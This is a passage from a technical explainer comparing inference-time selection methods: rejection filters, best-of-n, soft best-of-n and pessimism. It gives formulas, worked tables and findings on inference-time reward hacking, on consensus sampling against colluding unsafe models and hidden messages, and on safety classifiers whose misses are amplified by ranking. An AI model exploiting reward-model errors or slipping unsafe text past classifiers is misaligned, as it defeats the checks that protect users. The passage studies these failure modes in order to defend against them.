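Reliable Consensus Sampling is clearly more useful in these simulations, especially under collusion, where ordinary consensus sampling returned almost nothing from the safe models. But it also returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models in two of the three settings, and over 50% more in the third. Those answers are also riskier, because ordinary consensus sampling seldom accepts an unsafe model's text unless other models also give it a fairly high probability, whereas the trace phase returns texts that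 have already failed that test. The simulations didn't measure whether any answer was harmful.

The paper adds a feedback step that removes from similar tasks any model that gave high probability to an answer later found to be unsafe. In the simulations, about 90% of the models this step flagged were unsafe. The step works only if someone eventually recognises the harm, so it offers little protection against the hidden messages and security holes that Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling to address.

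## How does the filter compare with best-of-n selection?

Best-of-n draws n texts from the generator, scores each one and returns the text with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The filter accepts or rejects each text separately, whereas best-of-n compares the texts with one another, so a text needs a higher score to be returned as n grows.

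### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two texts have the same score, y wins when the first event happens and the second doesn't, so

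P(output = y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula for a finite set of texts with no ties.

The table shows best-of-n selection applied to the four-output example, with the density ratio d/g as the score. Output 2 has the highest ratio, followed by output 3, output 1 and the harmful output.

| n | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Harmful output | Distance from d |
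|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.188 | 0.0025 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.760 | 0.149 | 0.000006 | 0.360 |
| 16 | 0.00007 | 0.997 | 0.003 | Almost 0 | 0.597 |
| Density model, d | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns output 2 in 76% of cases, although its probability under d is only 40%. Drawing more samples makes the highest-scoring output even more likely, rather than bringing the distribution closer to d. Best-of-4 returns the harmful output only six times in a million, because all four draws would have to be harmful, whereas exact sampling from d returns it once in a thousand. For an ordinary prompt and a score that ranks the harmful text last, best-of-n is therefore very safe, but it removes most of the variety among the harmless answers.

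Best-of-n can return a text y only if y is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × g(y). So best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as probable as it is under the generator, whatever the score.

A second limit concerns the KL divergence of the output from the generator. Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers gave as the exact value, is only an upper bound. If the generator produces two outcomes equally often, best-of-n can at most make one of them certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. In the four-output example with n = 4, the true divergence is 0.55 nats and the formula gives 0.64.

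The formula is accurate when the same text is unlikely to come up twice in n draws. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Long answers sampled at normal temperatures usually meet this condition, but one-word answers and long answers sampled at a temperature near 0 don't.

### Scoring by d, by d/g or by a reward model

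Best-of-n favours short and predictable texts when d alone is the score, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. More draws make this worse, since the generator has more chances to produce a very short or repetitive reply.

Scoring by d/g removes most of the effect of length, but best-of-n then selects the text that the generator most underproduces relative to d. For the medical chatbot, that is the draw that reads most like the small model's prose and least like Llama's, which is the opposite of what the operator wants. The filter uses the same ratio but avoids this problem because it accepts every text whose ratio is at least M, so a ratio far above M gives no further advantage.

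A reward model is usually the better choice for ranking. It can score an answer by how well it fits the prompt, and it may give a low score to a text with a wrong dose, even when the error barely changes the text's probability. It also needs no text probabilities, so best-of-n works with a model whose provider returns only text. But a reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and there is no limit on how wrong that estimate can be for an unusual text.

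### The same number of draws

With no limit on tries, the filter makes 1/A(M) draws on average and can multiply a text's probability by at most 1/A(M). Best-of-n makes n draws and can multiply a text's probability by at most n. The two methods therefore have the same worst-case amplification when their average number of draws is the same.

The filter and best-of-n behave differently when the operator allows more draws. Suppose the generator produces a bad text once in a thousand draws, and the scorer wrongly rates it above everything else. Best-of-n returns this text whenever it is among the n draws. The filter always accepts it when it is drawn, but it also accepts other texts and returns the first one it accepts. In the table, M is fixed at a value where the filter accepts one draw in ten.

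| Draws allowed | Best-of-n returns the bad text | The filter returns the bad text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The filter's figure can't exceed 1%, because extra tries only reduce the chance of abstaining. This guarantee no longer holds if an operator uses the extra computation to raise M, because a higher M lowers A(M) and so raises the limit, 1/A(M).

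The two methods differ more when an attacker's prompt makes the generator write the harmful reply every time. Best-of-n then returns that reply, whatever n is and however the candidates are scored, because all the candidates are the same. The filter from the earlier example, with five tries and M = 0.1, returns it 4.9% of the time and otherwise abstains.

### Targets defined by a reward

Best-of-n doesn't aim at any particular distribution, but a reward model can define one. Suppose an operator wants a high average reward r(y) without moving far from the generator, and so maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from g. The solution is

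q(y) = g(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A small β gives more weight to reward, and a large one keeps the output close to the generator. (This β is unrelated to the β in earlier sections, and some papers write 1/β or λ for it.)

Rejection sampling can draw from this target exactly. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the acceptance probability is exp((r(y) − Rmax)/β). The generator's probability cancels, so the sampler needs only the rewards. However, it may need many draws. The expected number per accepted text is exp(Rmax/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the generator's texts. If nearly all texts have rewards close to 0, Z is close to 1 and the expected number of draws is close to exp(Rmax/β). For Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws, and halving β raises it to about 485 million.

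If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling takes far fewer draws, about ten when β = 0.1. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume such a spread and argue that replacing each score with its rank among the generator's texts roughly achieves it. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of texts (1 plus a Poisson count) and keeps the best. For the same average score, it diverges from the generator by at most 0.007 nats more than the exponential target does.

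*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes another approximation, which draws n texts and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). As n grows, the output approaches the exponential target, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, so reaching 0.1 nats takes at most three draws at β = 1 but may take 55,000 at β = 0.1.

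Soft best-of-n can also imitate a density model. With log(d(y)/g(y)) as the reward and β = 1, the target is g(y) × d(y)/g(y), which is d(y). In the four-output example, soft best-of-4 returns the outputs 43%, 38%, 19% and 0.14% of the time, a total variation distance of 0.034 from d. Ordinary best-of-4 with the same ratios is ten times further from d. The filter does better than both in this example because it samples exactly from d, using 1.33 draws on average, but unlike soft best-of-n it needs a valid M. Soft best-of-n always returns an output, so it gives no protection against a prompt that makes every draw harmful.

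### When more draws make the answers worse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A text can win because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Most winners are good texts when there are few draws, but as the number of draws grows, the sample is more likely to include texts that the reward model greatly overrates, and these beat good texts with accurate scores.

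Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how the accuracy of best-of-n changes with n, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The decline isn't inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single peak is easy to search for. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds it from a sample of texts with both kinds of score, but someone has to supply the true scores.

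*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare many values of n using texts already drawn from the generator. By the formula above, best-of-n multiplies a text's probability by about n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which for a given n depends only on the text's rank. Reweighting the stored texts by this factor gives an estimate of how best-of-n would perform at each n, without requiring any text's probability. In tests on GSM8K, the values of n chosen with this method worked well.

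Smoothing also helps when the reward model is poor. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested soft best-of-n on OLMo-2 1B with one strong and one weak reward model. With the weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n. Soft best-of-n declined less because it never makes a text more than exp(Rmax/β) times as probable as it is under the generator, however large n is. When the reward model is accurate, ordinary best-of-n is better according to their theory.

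Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual texts. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from the reward. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the penalized reward fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ranking by the penalty alone gave 22.1% at n = 512, even though the network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the reward model apparently made selection worse on those tasks.

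### Why best-of-n degrades, and a target that doesn't

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the decline mathematically. They compare a selection method with an ideal distribution q, and measure how far its average true reward falls short of q's. Two quantities determine how small this shortfall can be:

- ε, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the generator's own texts
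- C, the coverage, which is the average of q(y)/g(y) over texts drawn from q

A high C means the generator rarely writes texts that are likely under q. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C × ε, because the reward model doesn't contain enough information.

For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

Rmax × C/n + √n × ε.

The first term is the risk that none of the drawn texts is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from errors in the reward model. Selection makes no text more than n times as probable, so the average squared error on the selected texts is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε.

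For example, if Rmax = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants, the best choice is n ≈ 217, which gives a bound of 0.22. At n = 10,000 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The limit for any method is about 0.04. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n actually degrades in proportion to √n, and others in which no choice of n reaches the limit.

Best-of-n does much better if the largest value of q(y)/g(y) is small. That value is the smallest valid M for sampling exactly from q, and n needs to be only somewhat larger than M. When answers are either right or wrong, every correct answer can have the same ratio. The average ratio then equals the largest, and best-of-n with the right n is close to the best possible.

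Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, aims at a target in which a text's probability rises linearly with its reward:

q(y) = g(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β).

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and texts with rewards below λ are never returned. The ratio q(y)/g(y) can't exceed 1 + Rmax/β. For Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 11, compared with up to 22,000 for the exponential target. The algorithm has four steps:

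1. Draw N texts from the generator and compute their rewards.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) averages 1 over these texts.
3. Set M = (Rmax − λ)/β and run the usual rejection test on up to N draws, accepting each with probability max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)/M.
4. If all of them fail, return one more draw from the generator.

This method is rejection sampling with a target defined by a reward instead of a density model, and it doesn't need text probabilities. The number of samples, N, only has to be slightly larger than Rmax/β.

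Suppose the reward model in the four-output example wrongly gives the harmful reply the highest reward. The last four columns show how often each method returns each output, with β = 0.1 for both targets.

| Output | g | Reward | Best-of-4 | Best-of-100 | Exponential target | Linear target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 6% | Almost 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 64% | 0.6% | 40% | 63% |
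| 3 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 12% | Almost 0% | 7% | 16.5% |
| 4 (harmful) | 0.05 | 1.0 | 19% | 99.4% | 49% | 20.5% |

The linear target takes 4.1 draws per text on average and returns the harmful reply 20.5% of the time, about as often as best-of-4 and four times as often as the generator alone. Allowing a hundred draws doesn't change this rate, while best-of-100 returns the harmful reply almost every time. Pessimism limits how far a wrong reward can move the output, but it doesn't correct the reward.

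For a fixed β, the upper bound on the shortfall of inference-time pessimism doesn't grow with N, and with the best β it matches the best bound any method can achieve. Actual performance can still fall a little as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees.

### How much does pessimism help in practice?

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, on mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and on harder mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows their results for Phi-3-Mini, a small model from 2024, with up to 8,192 draws per question. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draw, and the reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

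| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | +0.87 | +5.61 | +12.03 | +12.44 |
| | Best-of-n | −5.61 | +4.10 | +12.12 | +13.12 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.71 | +14.29 | +24.48 | +21.12 |
| | Best-of-n | −5.61 | +7.57 | +25.41 | +16.20 |
| MATH | Pessimism | +3.41 | +18.36 | +41.47 | +26.72 |
| | Best-of-n | +3.32 | +15.36 | +41.74 | +21.72 |

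The methods differed most clearly on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection and pessimism did about as well as no selection. With the two stronger reward models, the methods nearly tied on that task. The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks, so many of the remaining differences aren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case.

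The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each task while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 draws. An operator with some labelled answers would choose a smaller n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, say that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed pessimism in those experiments, in either accuracy or the number of draws. Yu and colleagues call pessimism too conservative, because it holds back good unusual answers as much as bad ones. (Block is an author of all three papers.)

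Sriraman and Block also question measuring success by average reward. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of a reward may mean little. They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that a selected answer is better than a fresh draw from the generator. By this measure, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, and pessimism can do much worse. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n can't exceed n/(n + 1), even with a perfect scorer, but this limit is already 91% for ten draws.

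Best-of-n still gets worse at large n by this measure. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose that the operator draw N texts, keep the top N/M by score and return one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the operator picks at random from the top 100. No text becomes more than about M times as probable as under the generator, however large N is, so the bad text that best-of-1000 returned 63% of the time comes up about 1% of the time. If the scores are accurate, the win rate is about 95%, compared with 91% for best-of-10, which has the same limit on amplification. The extra draws improve the estimate of which texts belong in the top tenth without increasing the damage a wrong score can do.

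This makes pessimism hard to recommend in general over the simpler methods. The case for it is strongest when the reward model is weak, the size of a reward is meaningful, and the operator has no labelled answers for choosing n.

### Filtering first and ranking afterwards

A chatbot can use both methods, with a filter to remove unsafe outputs and a reward model to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can fail when the filter is a trained safety classifier. Suppose 1% of the generator's texts are unsafe, pass the classifier and outscore every safe text. Best-of-100 then returns one of them at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99% of the time. This can happen even when the classifier's average error is tiny, because the ranking step selects the few unsafe texts that the classifier missed.

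Limiting the amplification helps here too, though it can't remove the unsafe texts that already pass the classifier. Suppose 1% of the texts that pass are unsafe, and the density ratio of the final output to all the texts that pass, averaged over the final output, is at most 2. Then, by the theorem of Wachi and colleagues, at most 11% of answers are unsafe for any number of draws.

A density-model filter gives a stronger guarantee in the same position. The operator draws n texts, discards those that fail the ratio test, and returns the remaining text with the highest reward, or abstains if none remains. The filter's limit for T tries still applies, with n in place of T:

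P(output = y) ≤ n × d(y)/M.

The limit holds for every prompt and every reward model, because ranking can return only texts that passed the filter. If d assigns harmful texts a total probability of one in a billion, then with a cap of c = 100 and n = 16, the system returns a harmful text at most 1.6 times in a million. As with the filter alone, the guarantee is much weaker if the cap has to grow with the length of the text.

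An early system, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), applied rejection first and ranking second. It drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified. For harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic fell from 44% to 5%. For toxic prompts, it fell only from 87% to 31%, probably in part because the system had to return something even when all four draws were bad. The researchers also found that methods for reducing toxicity suppressed harmless text about marginalised groups. Abstention would not have fixed this problem, because errors in the toxicity scores caused it.

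### The methods side by side

| | Density-model filter, up to T tries | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | Proportional to min(g(y), d(y)/M) when it answers | F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ | Approaches g(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z | Approaches g(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) |
| Draws | At most T, and no more than 1/A(M) on average | n | n | Around Rmax/β, times a logarithm |
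| Text probabilities | From both models | Only if the score uses them | Only if the score uses them | None |
| Abstention | Yes | No | No | No |
| Most that a wrong score can multiply a text's probability | 1/A(M) | n | n or exp(Rmax/β), whichever is smaller | About 1 + Rmax/β |
| Best use | Keeping forbidden texts rare on every prompt | Finding the best answer with a good scorer and a tuned n | Approximating a target without a bounding constant | Using many draws with a weak reward model |
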